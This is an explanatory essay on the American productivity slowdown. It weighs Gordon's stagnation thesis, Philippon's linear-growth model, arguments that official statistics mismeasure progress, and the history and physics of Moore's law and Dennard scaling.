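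Economists have never agreed on the cause of the slowdown. Oil is an obvious candidate because its price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, but TFP growth was still only 0.7 percent a year between 1981 and 1997, even though oil prices collapsed in 1986. Fernald's earlier work on roads proposed another cause. It found that the industries that relied most on vehicles slowed the most after 1973, which suggests that the interstate highways had given productivity a large boost that a second network could not repeat.

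Productivity growth recovered in the mid-1990s, mainly because of computers, and for about eight years output per hour grew faster than it had in the post-war boom. According to Fernald (2014), productivity growth slowed before the recession of 2008, and evidence from different states and industries rules out the housing and finance bubble as the explanation. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use it heavily. He concludes that productivity growth had returned to its normal pace, about that of 1973–95, after nearly a decade of exceptional gains from computing.

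According to Federal Reserve figures, output per hour grew 1.7 percent a year from 1890 to 1918, 2.7 percent in the 1920s, 1.8 percent from 1930 to 1947 and 3.2 percent from 1948 to 1973. The average of these rates, weighted by the length of each period, is 2.3 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for 1974–2016. Growth therefore fell by less than a quarter from its 1890–1973 average, but by well over a third from its rate during the post-war boom. The stagnation thesis rests on the comparison with the longer period, so writers who illustrate it with the post-war boom exaggerate their case.

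### Gordon's argument

Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) is the fullest defence of the view that the fast decades were exceptional. Between 1870 and 1970, American homes acquired electricity, gas, running water, sewers and telephones. Cars and tractors replaced horses, and people stopped hauling water and coal by hand. Gordon argues that changes like these can happen only once and that later improvements are refinements. After jets replaced trains, for example, later aircraft could offer little more speed.

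He accepts that computing was also a revolution, but thinks it was narrower. It changed communication, entertainment and office work but left food, clothing, housing and transport much as they were. In his view, businesses had made their main gains from it by about 2004, when the revival ended. He also expected growth to slow because of an ageing population, rising inequality, public debt and the end of the long increase in schooling, though these would hold back incomes even if invention continued as before.

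One difficulty for this account is that productivity grew fastest decades after electric light and the petrol engine arrived around 1880. Gordon's explanation, as the economist Thomas Philippon (2022) summarises it in *Additive Growth*, is that inventors first had to perfect follow-on inventions such as the piston-engined aircraft and television, and factories had to acquire machines that could use the new horsepower and electricity. Much of the progress therefore came between 1928 and 1950.

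The historian Paul David showed in 1990 that factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around them, which took about forty years. Optimists argue that the gains from computers are delayed in the same way. People can use this argument to explain away almost any disappointment, but it does imply a rough date. If computing took as long as electricity, which needed half a century from the first power stations to the 1930s, the large gains would be due about now, counting from the microprocessor of 1971.

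Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and a colleague of Gordon's at Northwestern University, objects that Gordon underrates what new scientific tools make possible. Fast computers and cheap gene sequencing let researchers ask questions that earlier generations could not, and nobody in 1870 could have listed the inventions of the next century. Every invention happens only once, including those made when growth was fast, so growth will stay slow only if future inventions matter less than past ones. The history of earlier inventions such as plumbing cannot establish that they will. Gordon has a good explanation of why the post-war boom ended, but his forecast is much less secure, and productivity has grown faster since 2019 than he expected.

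### The pickup since 2019

Output per hour rose 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Citing the same release, the Tribune (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth rose from 0.6 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 to 1.0 percent between 2019 and 2025, which accounts for a little more than half of the improvement. TFP grew 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025.

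Little of the recent productivity growth has reached workers' pay so far. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose only 1.0 percent after inflation, less than half as fast as productivity. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and puts productivity growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7 percent a year. ChatGPT was released a few weeks before the acceleration began, which makes AI a tempting explanation. Economists cited by ColoradoBiz say that investment in AI is raising output while firms hire fewer people.

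AI could raise productivity through investment in data centres, which adds to output and then to capital per hour, or by helping workers and managers get more done, which would appear mostly in TFP. The Bureau's detailed capital figures, which end in 2024, show no sign of a hardware boom. Computers and other information-processing equipment contributed 0.5 points a year to capital growth from 2019 to 2022 but only 0.3 points in 2024, while research and software contributed more. Spending on data centres in 2025 and 2026 may change this.

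The Productivity Institute described AI adoption in late 2025 as limited but rising, with early signs of benefits in large firms. Widespread use therefore came too late to explain an acceleration that began in 2023. In *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted*, Poleg charts Fernald's series up to June 2026 and finds no sustained acceleration in the AI years. The series corrects for how intensively firms use people and machines. Other possible causes of the 2023 acceleration include the wave of job changes after the pandemic, which may have moved people into more productive work, and the many new businesses founded at the time. Surveys of firms provide more direct evidence about AI than national totals do.

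Six years is too short to settle much, and the pandemic distorted the early figures. Measured labour composition jumped 2.8 percent in 2020 because businesses laid off their less-skilled workers first, then fell 0.8 percent the next year as businesses reopened. The computing revival had lasted longer than the present one has so far when it ended.

### Philippon's case for linear growth

Philippon rejects the assumption, made in every comparison above, that steady progress means growth at a constant percentage rate. He compares two models of TFP, $A$. In the exponential model, which economists have used since the 1950s, TFP is expected to grow by the same percentage $g$ each year, and in the linear model by the same amount $b$.

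Thomas Philippon's "Additive Growth" finds that American total factor productivity, set at 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase was 2.45 percent of the level at first, but only 0.9 percent by 2019, when the level had reached about 2.8. On this reading, the yearly increase did not shrink in 1973, and economists see a slowdown only because they expected productivity to grow exponentially rather than linearly.

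In his main test, Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 who have the TFP figures since 1947. One fits an exponential to them and the other fits a line, and each predicts TFP up to 2019. The two models fit the data up to 1983 equally well. After that, the line stays close to the actual path while the exponential rises far above it. (An exponential through his values for 1947 and 1983 would reach about 3.5 in 2019.) Testing the models on years after 1983 is the right approach because almost any smooth curve can fit the past.

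He then has both forecasters update their estimates every year and predict ten years ahead. For the United States between 1890 and 2019, the exponential forecaster's typical error is about a quarter larger than the linear forecaster's, and more than 40 percent larger for forecasts twenty years ahead. The linear forecaster is also more accurate in all 23 countries he studies. Countries that were catching up with the United States are weaker evidence, since their growth tends to slow as they run out of foreign technology to copy, regardless of how fast the frontier advances.

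Some slowdowns remain under the linear model. In the euro area, the yearly increment in TFP fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards, in units of American TFP in 1947, and in Japan it fell from 0.029 to 0.012. The American, Danish and Swedish increments held steady or rose.

A single straight line cannot describe all of history, however. If American TFP is extended backwards from 1890 at its pace at the time, it reaches zero around 1831. Philippon therefore allows the slope to change. He dates one break in the United States to about 1930, when factories and homes adopted electricity on a large scale and the yearly increment more than tripled. For earlier centuries he estimates British TFP from income per head and finds breaks between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. He connects the 1830 and 1930 breaks with "general-purpose technologies", inventions such as electricity that change most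 other technologies. The break in the 1600s is harder to explain, and he suggests that people may have begun to work longer hours.

Computing produced no such break. American TFP fell below the trend line in the late 1970s and picked up from the late 1980s. Philippon speculates that electricity was fading as a source of growth and information technology was replacing it. If so, computing kept the trend line from flattening, which is a large effect but much smaller than that of electricity.

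### The trend or the errors

Objections came quickly. *Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how probable the actual data would be under each model. For American TFP since 1954, the data are about 50 times as probable under the linear model. But most of that advantage comes from how each model treats random errors. With an error $\varepsilon_t$ each year, the models are

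$$A_t = A_{t-1} + b + \varepsilon_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_t = A_{t-1}(1+g)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}.$$

In the linear model, a typical error is a fixed number of points. An error of 0.03 is 3 percent of TFP when the level is 1, but about 1 percent when the level is 2.8. Fluctuations therefore shrink in percentage terms as TFP rises, while in the exponential model they stay the same. American growth did become steadier over these decades, which favors the linear model, though the cause probably had nothing to do with the shape of the trend. When the post lets the errors shrink over time in both models, the ratio in favor of linear growth falls from 50 to 1.56. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability of linear growth at 61 percent.

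The post also compares the models on several centuries of British data, with breaks in both at Philippon's dates. The exponential beats the line by a factor of 3,742. According to the post, that number shouldn't be taken literally, because the software may have failed to find the best version of either model. Still, the result suggests that the line's advantage over decades doesn't hold over centuries.

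In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compare exponential and linear models of TFP growth. They start by giving the exponential model a 90 percent chance of being right. They then update this probability year by year, based on how likely the observed TFP was under each model when using only data available ten years earlier. Until about 1960 the data hardly favour either model. By the end of the sample, in 2022, the linear model has a probability close to 1, even when the size of the errors is allowed to change three times over the period. In a simpler comparison of the central forecasts alone, the linear model's average squared error is less than half the exponential model's.

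This answers much of the objection about errors, but ten-year forecasts made every year overlap, so the method counts one long stretch of slow growth many times. Jones and colleagues deliberately make their probabilities respond less sharply to the data, partly because both models may be inexact. They accept that they cannot rule out a path that bends upwards only slightly.

They add that professional forecasters have long predicted productivity in line with the linear model. This is weak evidence for that model, because someone who believed in exponential growth but cut the rate after each disappointing decade would make nearly the same forecasts. The safest conclusion is that TFP has not grown exponentially at a constant rate since the war. It is much harder to tell whether it has grown linearly or exponentially at a falling rate.

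The table below uses the Bureau's figures as a rough check. Philippon includes gains from education in TFP, so the table adds the contribution of workers' skills to TFP growth. It then converts the result into points, with 1948 set at 100.

| Period | Growth per year | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.0% | 2.6 |
| 1973–1997 | 0.7% | 1.2 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.9% | 3.9 |
| 2005–2018 | 0.7% | 1.6 |
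| 2019–2025 | 1.3% | 3.3 |

Productivity growth averaged 0.9 percent, or 1.8 points, a year from 1973 to 2018. The percentage rate fell by more than half after 1973, while the annual gain in points fell by less than a third. On these data, measuring growth in points instead of percent removes about half of the slowdown, but growth in the quarter-century after 1973 looks poor by either measure.

### What linear growth would imply

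If TFP grows linearly, living standards can still rise by a larger amount each year, because higher TFP makes it worthwhile to install more machines. In the standard growth model, output per hour ends up proportional to $A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, so with $\alpha$ at 0.3, doubling TFP multiplies output per hour by about 2.7. The percentage growth rate still falls towards zero. Philippon estimates that with a constant population, American output in 2060 would be about twice its 2020 level under exponential growth and about 1.6 times under linear growth.

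The two models also differ in how much one discovery helps the next. Philippon considers what would have happened if the surge of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, every later advance would have built on the higher level, and output per hour today would be twice what it is, which he finds implausible. Under linear growth, it would be about 15 percent higher. He thinks Moore's law comes closer to the exponential pattern because engineers use chips to design chips. But he finds it hard to name other examples and doubts that services could behave this way "short of a true AI revolution".

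Kurzweil predicts a singularity because he assumes that progress speeds up further progress. Philippon instead models new knowledge as arriving at a fixed rate, regardless of how much people already know, which rules out a singularity.

In Philippon's combined model, growth is linear in most years, but each year there is a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of a break, when a new general-purpose technology resets the increment in proportion to TFP at that time. The new increments were 0.35 percent of TFP in the 1600s, 0.8 percent in 1830 and 3.3 percent around 1930. Progress has therefore accelerated over the centuries, but in rare jumps separated by long decelerations. Three jumps are too few to show whether the next would be larger or when it might come.

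## Whether the statistics miss technological progress

Philippon fitted his linear and exponential models to official productivity figures, which depend on price indexes just as real incomes do. If an index overstates inflation by half a percentage point a year, productivity and real incomes appear to grow half a point too slowly.

Some economists therefore suspect that the statistics exaggerate the slowdown. They think price indexes understate improvements in quality and the benefits of new products, and that services such as Google and Facebook add little to measured output because people use them without paying. A phone that replaces a camera, a road atlas and records may even lower measured output, because people stop buying those things.

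### How statisticians adjust for quality

Suppose a firm sells 100 computers a year at $1,000 each, and this year's model is twice as fast as last year's. Sales are $100,000 in both years. If statisticians treat the two models as the same product, neither the price nor real output has changed. If they treat speed as the product, its price has halved and real output has doubled.

The first answer ignores the improvement, and the second assumes that buyers value a computer only for its speed. To find something better, statisticians can compare the prices of different models on sale at the same time. This method, hedonic regression, estimates an equation such as

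$$\ln p_i = a + b \ln s_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the price of model $i$ and $s_i$ is its speed. (Real versions include memory and other features.) If $b$ is 0.5, a computer that is twice as fast sells for $2^{0.5}$, or 1.41, times as much. This year's model would then have cost about $1,414 last year, and it now costs $1,000. Its quality-adjusted price has fallen by 29 percent, and real output has risen by 41 percent.

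*Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) traces the official use of this method for computers to government research in the 1980s. Statisticians adjust many other prices for quality too. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that quality adjustments lowered American consumer price inflation by 1.8 percentage points in 1995. The official figures therefore already include a good deal of quality improvement, and the dispute is about how much they leave out.

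New products are harder to account for in a price index. In the best-known example, the economist William Nordhaus estimated the price of light itself, from open fires to electric bulbs, and found that it had fallen far more than a conventional index of lamp and fuel prices would show. An index that tracks the price of lamp oil and later the price of electricity leaves out what a household gained by switching from one to the other. Statisticians also add new products late. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by around 80 percent.

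The Boskin Commission, which reported to the US Senate in 1996, concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation. According to Byrne and colleagues, the commission estimated that missed quality improvements in new goods alone accounted for at least 0.5 percent a year. Mark Bils and Peter Klenow later found larger effects, while Charles Schultze and Christopher Mackie argued for a smaller one. The statistical agencies had adopted many of the commission's recommendations by 2004.

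### Whether the bias has grown

If inflation since 1967 had been half a point a year lower than the deflator shows, the median household's income would have risen by about 108 percent instead of 56. But the same correction applies to the years before 1973. The growth rates of median income given earlier, 3 percent a year before 1973 and 0.7 percent since, would become 3.5 and 1.2. Growth since 1973 would look better, but it would still be 2.3 points a year slower than before.

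Mismeasurement can therefore explain a slowdown only if the errors have grown. Nordhaus's example is some evidence against that, because the switch to electric light happened long before 1973.

Cowen came to believe in stagnation for this reason. Arnold Kling, an economist writing on Econlib, reports that Cowen decided progress in durable goods before 1973 must have been as hard to measure as progress in computers since. Kling disagrees because the variety of products has grown faster in recent decades. He imagines offering people a choice between today's median income with today's goods and prices, and the 1973 median plus 25 percent with the goods and prices of 1973. He thinks so many would refuse to go back that the stagnation thesis fails. His readers replied that the thesis compares progress since 1973 with progress before it, and that someone in 1973 would have been even less willing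 to go back to 1936. Cowen confirmed that they had understood him correctly. Kling's thought experiment shows that life has improved since 1973 by more than the income figures suggest, but not when it improved fastest.

### Computer prices

Information technology is the obvious place to look for a growing bias. Byrne and colleagues rebuilt the price indexes for computers and communications equipment from detailed studies of particular products, using consistent methods back to the 1940s. They found that the official statistics for computers had become less accurate. Between 1995 and 2004, the official index fell by 19 percent a year and the rebuilt index by 27 percent. Over the next ten years, the official decline slowed to 7 percent a year, while the rebuilt index still fell by 19 percent, so the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 12.

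From 2010 the official price index for personal computers moved almost exactly with their average price, which implausibly implies that computers did not improve at all for several years. One likely cause is the treatment of imports. Official prices of imported computers fell 14 percentage points a year more slowly than those of American ones, yet imports rose from 50 to 90 percent of the market. Buyers are unlikely to have switched to imports that were becoming relatively more expensive. Another cause is that statisticians adjusted for quality using technical features such as clock speed. When researchers used scores on practical tasks instead, the estimated price of processors fell over 20 percentage points a year faster.

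Even so, correcting the prices makes the slowdown after 2004 larger. American factories had mostly stopped making computers and communications equipment, and correcting the price of an imported computer adds little to American output. Domestic production of this equipment fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent by 2014. Overstating its price growth by 10 percentage points would therefore have hidden 0.29 points of output growth in the late 1990s and 0.05 points in 2014.

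For total factor productivity, better price indexes can even lower measured growth. Suppose that investment goods improve by $q$ percentage points a year more than the statistics show. Output then grows faster than reported, but so does the stock of capital that firms use to produce it. In the long run the correction to TFP growth is

$$\Delta g_{TFP} = (s_I - s_K)\,q,$$

where $s_I$ is the share of investment in output and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. If $q$ is 2, $s_I$ is 0.2 and $s_K$ is 0.35, output grows 0.4 points faster than reported. But capital contributes 0.7 points more, so TFP growth is 0.3 points lower.

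Byrne and colleagues admit that they know much less about software and specialised equipment, which make up about two-thirds of investment in information technology. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $1 million in 2008 to $1,000 in 2015, yet official prices for most kinds of specialised electronics have risen since the late 1990s. To test how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than reported after 2004, but not before. This assumption raised growth in output per hour by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

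Their industry figures may be the strongest evidence that the later slowdown was real. Productivity growth slowed after 2004 in about two-thirds of industries, and especially sharply in retail, wholesale and manufacturing, where output is relatively easy to measure. Unmeasured benefits from smartphones cannot explain why productivity growth slowed in retail.

### Products that new producers replace

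Aghion and colleagues study a different error, which can occur anywhere in the economy. When a competitor's better product replaces an existing one, statisticians have no earlier price from the same producer to compare with the new product's price. They usually assume that the price changed as much as the prices of similar products that survived. But competitors often win because they offer more for the money, so this assumption overstates inflation.

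In their example, total spending grows 4 percent in a year. Four-fifths of products do not change, and their prices rise 4 percent. A tenth are improved versions from the same producers, and another tenth are better products from new producers. Quality-adjusted prices fall 6 percent in both of these groups. True inflation is $0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 6 = 2$ percent, so real growth is 2 percent. Statisticians who leave out the new producers' products get $\frac{8}{9} \times 4 - \frac{1}{9} \times 6 = 2.9$ percent inflation and only 1.1 percent growth.

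Nobody has quality-adjusted prices for every new product, so Aghion and colleagues work backwards from market shares. If customers move from surviving producers to new ones, the new ones must be offering better value. How much better depends on $\sigma$, a measure of how readily customers switch:

$$\text{missing growth} = \frac{1}{\sigma - 1}\,\ln\frac{S_{t-1}}{S_t}$$

Here $S_{t-1}$ and $S_t$ are the survivors' market shares in successive years. With $\sigma$ at 3, a 1 percent fall in their share implies about half a percentage point of missing growth. If customers switch more readily, a smaller improvement is enough to cause the same loss of business.

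"Missing Growth from Creative Destruction" uses employment at American workplaces to stand for market shares, and finds that official figures missed 0.54 percentage points of growth a year between 1983 and 2013. Hotels, restaurants and shops account for over 60 percent of this and manufacturing for almost none, which is surprising if the missed growth reflects technological progress. Much of it may come from the spread of national chains. The method also assumes that a new branch gains business because it is better, when it may have done so because it opened in a growing suburb. Measuring a new workplace's market share after five years gives the 0.54 figure, but measuring it on entry gives only 0.23.

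The table puts these estimates beside those of Byrne and colleagues, whose figures also include business spending on "intangibles" such as training and reorganisation. All figures are in percentage points a year. The last column is a rough sum, because the two groups use slightly different periods (Aghion and colleagues use 1983–1995, 1996–2005 and 2006–2013).

| Period | Official growth in output per hour | Technology prices and intangibles | Replaced products | Corrected growth |
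|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1995 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 2.32 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.26 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 4.23 |
| 2004–2014 | 1.44 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 2.27 |

Growth slowed by 1.82 points after 2004 in the official figures and by 1.96 points in the corrected ones. Smaller corrections by Byrne and colleagues for internet access, online shopping, oil drilling and imports would reduce the corrected slowdown by about 0.2 points. On this evidence, growth was higher than reported in every period and slowed by about as much as the official figures show.

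### The missing $2.7 trillion

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculates in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016) how much value the statistics would have to be missing for the slowdown to be an illusion. If productivity had kept growing after 2004 as fast as it did in 1995–2004, American GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion (15 percent) higher, or $8,400 per person. The unmeasured benefits of new technology would have to have grown by that much between 2004 and 2015.

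Syverson compares this with estimates of what the internet is worth to its users beyond what they pay, which economists call consumer surplus. Most studies base their estimates on how much people will pay for faster access, since almost all the new services need it. Updated to 2015, these estimates range from $17 billion to $132 billion. Valuing the time people spend online gives $842 billion, but he had to count nearly 11 hours a day as leisure and value each hour at the average wage after tax. Even the $842 billion is less than a third of the missing output.

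The industries that make electronics, software and digital services produced only 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004. Their real output had grown 64 percent by 2015, according to official figures. To account for the missing $2.7 trillion, that output would have had to grow to almost five times its 2004 level. In *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (Marginal Revolution, 2016), Cowen cites Syverson's results and concludes that an undervalued technology sector does not explain much of the slowdown.

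Syverson also finds that productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries for which he has data, from an average of 2.6 percent a year to 1.4 percent. If unmeasured digital benefits were the cause, growth should have slowed most where digital technology is most important. But he finds no relationship between the size of the slowdown and either the share of households with broadband or the share of output from digital industries. This test is weaker than it looks, because people in all these countries use much the same free services, and the share of households with broadband is a poor measure of how much people benefit from them.

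His calculation also treats the growth of the 1995–2004 boom as normal, which makes the estimate of missing output larger. Growth after 2004 was nearly as fast as in 1974–1994, so compared with those years, hardly any output was missing in 2015. Anyone who considers the boom exceptional therefore has much less missing output to explain, and doesn't need hidden digital benefits to explain it.

### What free services are worth

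National accountants treat Google and Facebook as they have long treated broadcast television. The companies sell advertising to businesses, and the accounts record no sale to the people who use the service. One proposal would count the free service as something households receive in exchange for watching advertisements, and value it at what it costs to produce. Applied to newspapers and television as well, this would raise GDP by about 0.5 percent but change its growth rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because advertising is a small part of the economy and has not grown much faster than the rest.

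The cost of producing free digital services is a poor measure of what users gain from them. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh instead used the time people spend online to estimate that the benefit of these services grew by about $25 billion a year between 2002 and 2011. Byrne and colleagues calculate that this equals 0.3 percentage points of annual growth in business output. They don't think it should count as business output, because people produce much of the benefit themselves with their own time, as they do when they play football with their children. Even if one counts it, it equals about a sixth of the slowdown after 2004.

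In later experiments, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered people money to give up a service for a time. The smallest payment a person accepts is an estimate of what the service is worth to them. Many people wanted substantial sums to give up free services. This is probably the most direct evidence that GDP leaves out something important, though it is harder to turn into a growth rate.

Suppose that the average person would need to be paid $500 a year to give up a social network that did not exist ten years ago. The benefit has then grown by an average of $50 a year, which adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth for someone with an income of $50,000. The values people put on separate services also can't simply be added up, because someone may ask much more to give up all messaging services than the total they would ask to give up each one while keeping the others. A person may also want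 to stay on a network mainly because their friends are there, and would ask less if everybody left together.

Comparing recent growth with earlier growth is a greater difficulty. Nobody ran such experiments on radio in the 1930s or television in the 1950s, which were free to anyone with a set. People would presumably have wanted far more to give up clean piped water or antibiotics, which cost them little compared with the benefit. Adding the full value of free services to recent growth while leaving earlier growth as reported would make almost any period look better than the one before it.

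The same problem will arise with free AI chatbots. The statistics would understate annual productivity growth by one percentage point only if the chatbots' unmeasured value rose by 1 percent of output every year. A large but stable benefit would not affect the growth rate.

### The slowdown after 1973

All of these tests concern the slowdown after 2004. The stagnation thesis depends more on the slowdown after 1973, for which there is less evidence, though that evidence gives somewhat more support to the view that the statistics miss progress. Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1994 that the earlier slowdown was greatest in industries whose output is hard to measure. Statisticians may have missed more progress in those industries, or services may be harder to improve.

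The corrections in the table add about 0.8 points to annual growth between 1978 and 1995. If the official figures had missed nothing before 1973, correcting them would cut the slowdown in output per hour from 1.4 points to about 0.6. The actual reduction is smaller because the figures missed some growth in the earlier period too. Byrne and colleagues find that official prices for information technology fell too slowly by 2 points a year between 1947 and 1978, and by 2.2 points between 1978 and 1995. Firms spent a larger share of their investment on such equipment in the later period, so a similar error had a larger effect on measured growth, but this increase can account for only part of the 0.3 points that the table attributes to technology and intangibles. New producers were also replacing old ones in the 1950s, when supermarkets and motels were spreading.

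Health care is the largest omission from these corrections, because the method of Aghion and colleagues assigns it no missing growth, while Americans have spent a growing share of their income on it. Better treatments at the same price may therefore have gone uncounted more often in recent decades. But the earlier decades had antibiotics and the polio vaccine, whose benefits also far exceeded their price. Mismeasurement probably accounts for some of the slowdown after 1973, but it could explain all of it only if the errors since then were much larger than anyone has found and the errors before then were close to zero.

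## What chips have gained and what each gain costs

Counting transistors, the tiny electrical switches that do a chip's calculations, doesn't require a price index, so the data on chips are free of most of the measurement disputes over incomes and productivity. They are the best evidence that progress has been exponential. How much technological progress Moore's law represents depends on how much of the growth in transistor counts came from better transistors rather than larger chips, and on how much people had to spend to get it.

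### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his first forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964, each showing the number of components per chip at which a component cost least. He was predicting how this number would grow, and it is lower than the largest number of components that anyone could fit on a chip.

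Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explains why there is a cheapest size. A simple chip costs about as much to make and package as a slightly more complex one, so extra components spread the same cost more thinly. But every component is also something that can fail. As a simplified model, suppose that a chip costs $C$ to make, that each of its $n$ components works with probability $p$, and that one fault ruins the chip. Then

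$$\text{cost per component} = \frac{C}{n\,p^{\,n}}.$$

If $C$ is $10 and $p$ is 98 percent, a component costs $1.22 on a chip with 10 components and $0.55 on a chip with 50. It costs $2.84 on a chip with 200, because hardly any chips that large work. The cost per component is lowest at about 50 components, which was also Moore's estimate for 1965. If engineers raise $p$ to 99.9 percent, the lowest cost is less than 3 cents per component, on a chip with 1,000 components. Better manufacturing thus raises the most economical number of components and lowers the cost of each one.

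Moore recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995) that the cheapest chip of 1962 had about ten components. In 1965 he expected chips to have 1,000 components by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. The popular version of Moore's law leaves out cost, although the lower cost per component is what made it worthwhile to put more components on a chip.

By 1975 the most complex chips had roughly kept to Moore's projection. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth in the number of components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explained a factor of 640 out of a total increase of about 65,000 times. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, mainly from wasting less space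 between components.

The newest memory chips had so little empty space left that Moore expected at most another factor of four from that last source. Growth by a factor of 640 in 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years, close to the two-year doubling he forecast for the end of the decade. He saw no fundamental obstacle to larger chips, because manufacturers could keep reducing defects as long as the savings justified the effort.

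### From 2,300 transistors to 336 billion

The 4004, which Intel introduced in 1971 as its first microprocessor, had 2,300 transistors, a count that the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor* confirms. Blackwell, the AI processor that Nvidia announced in 2024, has 208 billion. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2 \frac{208{,}000{,}000{,}000}{2{,}300} \approx 26.4,$$

or one every 2.0 years for 53 years. Nvidia presented the next processor, Rubin, in January 2026. It has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), which makes 27.1 doublings in 55 years and leaves the average at 2.0. The latest step was slower, however. An increase of 62 percent in two years is a doubling every 2.9 years.

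Unlike the 4004, which was a single chip, Blackwell also consists of two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, joined so that software can treat them as one processor. Each die is about as large as chip-printing equipment allows. According to The Next Platform, each has 104 billion transistors. The previous generation, Hopper, had 80 billion on one die, so the count rose by 160 percent per product but by only 30 percent per die.

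If two joined dies count as one chip, it is unclear how large a group of dies could also count as one. SiliconANGLE reports that a rack of 72 Rubin processors, with all its other chips, contains 220 trillion transistors. For a time, Nvidia planned to name its racks by the number of dies rather than processors. Lockwood notes that this changed the number in the name from 72 to 144, although the number of processors stayed the same.

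Moore would probably not have objected to packaging dies together, since he wrote in 1965 that building large systems from smaller, separately packaged pieces might prove cheaper. Users get the extra computing however Nvidia assembles it. But joining two dies provides only one doubling, and a second doubling this way takes four dies, with four times the silicon of one.

Larger dies have had a greater effect on the count. The 4004 measured about 12 square millimetres, and Intel calls it one of the smallest microprocessors ever sold. The printing equipment limits a die to about 858 square millimetres, so Blackwell's two dies have up to 140 times the area of the 4004. Area therefore accounts for as many as seven of the 26 doublings. The other 19 came from fitting more transistors into each square millimetre, at a rate of one doubling every 2.8 years. Density has still risen about 600,000-fold,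 and few other technologies have improved nearly as much.

### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) worked out how to achieve all three together.

In the transistors they studied, current flows through a channel in the silicon. A gate sits above the channel, with a thin insulator between them. When the voltage on the gate passes a threshold, the transistor switches on. Dennard and colleagues proposed dividing every length by the same factor $\kappa$, including the thickness of the insulator, and dividing the voltages by $\kappa$ too. They also multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by $\kappa$. Since voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the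 same and electrons move as fast as before, over a shorter distance. The rest follows in a few steps:

- The current $I$ through each transistor falls to $1/\kappa$ of its old value.
- Capacitance $C$, the charge a circuit must store for each volt, is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator. Area falls by $\kappa^2$ and thickness by $\kappa$, so $C$ falls to $1/\kappa$.
- The time a circuit takes to switch is proportional to $VC/I$, which also falls to $1/\kappa$, so the circuit runs $\kappa$ times faster.
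- The power it uses is $VI$, which falls to $1/\kappa^2$.
- Its area falls to $1/\kappa^2$ as well, so power per unit of area does not change.

With $\kappa$ at 1.4, a manufacturer can fit twice as many transistors on the same area of silicon. Each one switches 40 percent faster and uses half the power, so the chip gets no hotter. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors at a fifth of the usual size, with channels of 1 micrometre instead of 5. After rescaling, the measured currents matched those of the larger transistors, although the researchers thought such an exact match was partly luck.

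Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that without Dennard scaling, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt from the heat they give off.

### Why power stopped falling

The 1974 paper also identified the effect that would later end this kind of scaling. A transistor below its threshold voltage $V_t$ still lets a little current through, and the amount depends exponentially on the threshold:

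$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_t/S}$$

The quantity $S$ depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. If $S$ is 0.1 volts, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts increases the leakage a hundredfold. Leakage mattered little when chips had a few thousand transistors with high thresholds, but it matters a great deal in chips with hundreds of millions.

Horowitz, Alon and colleagues described the result in 2005 in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. The supply voltage of microprocessors fell from 5 volts in the mid-1990s to about 1.3 volts a few generations later, then almost stopped falling. Designers could not lower the threshold voltage further without wasting too much power on leakage, and lowering only the supply voltage slowed the transistors. The gate insulator had also become so thin that electrons passed straight through it, until manufacturers switched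 to a different material.

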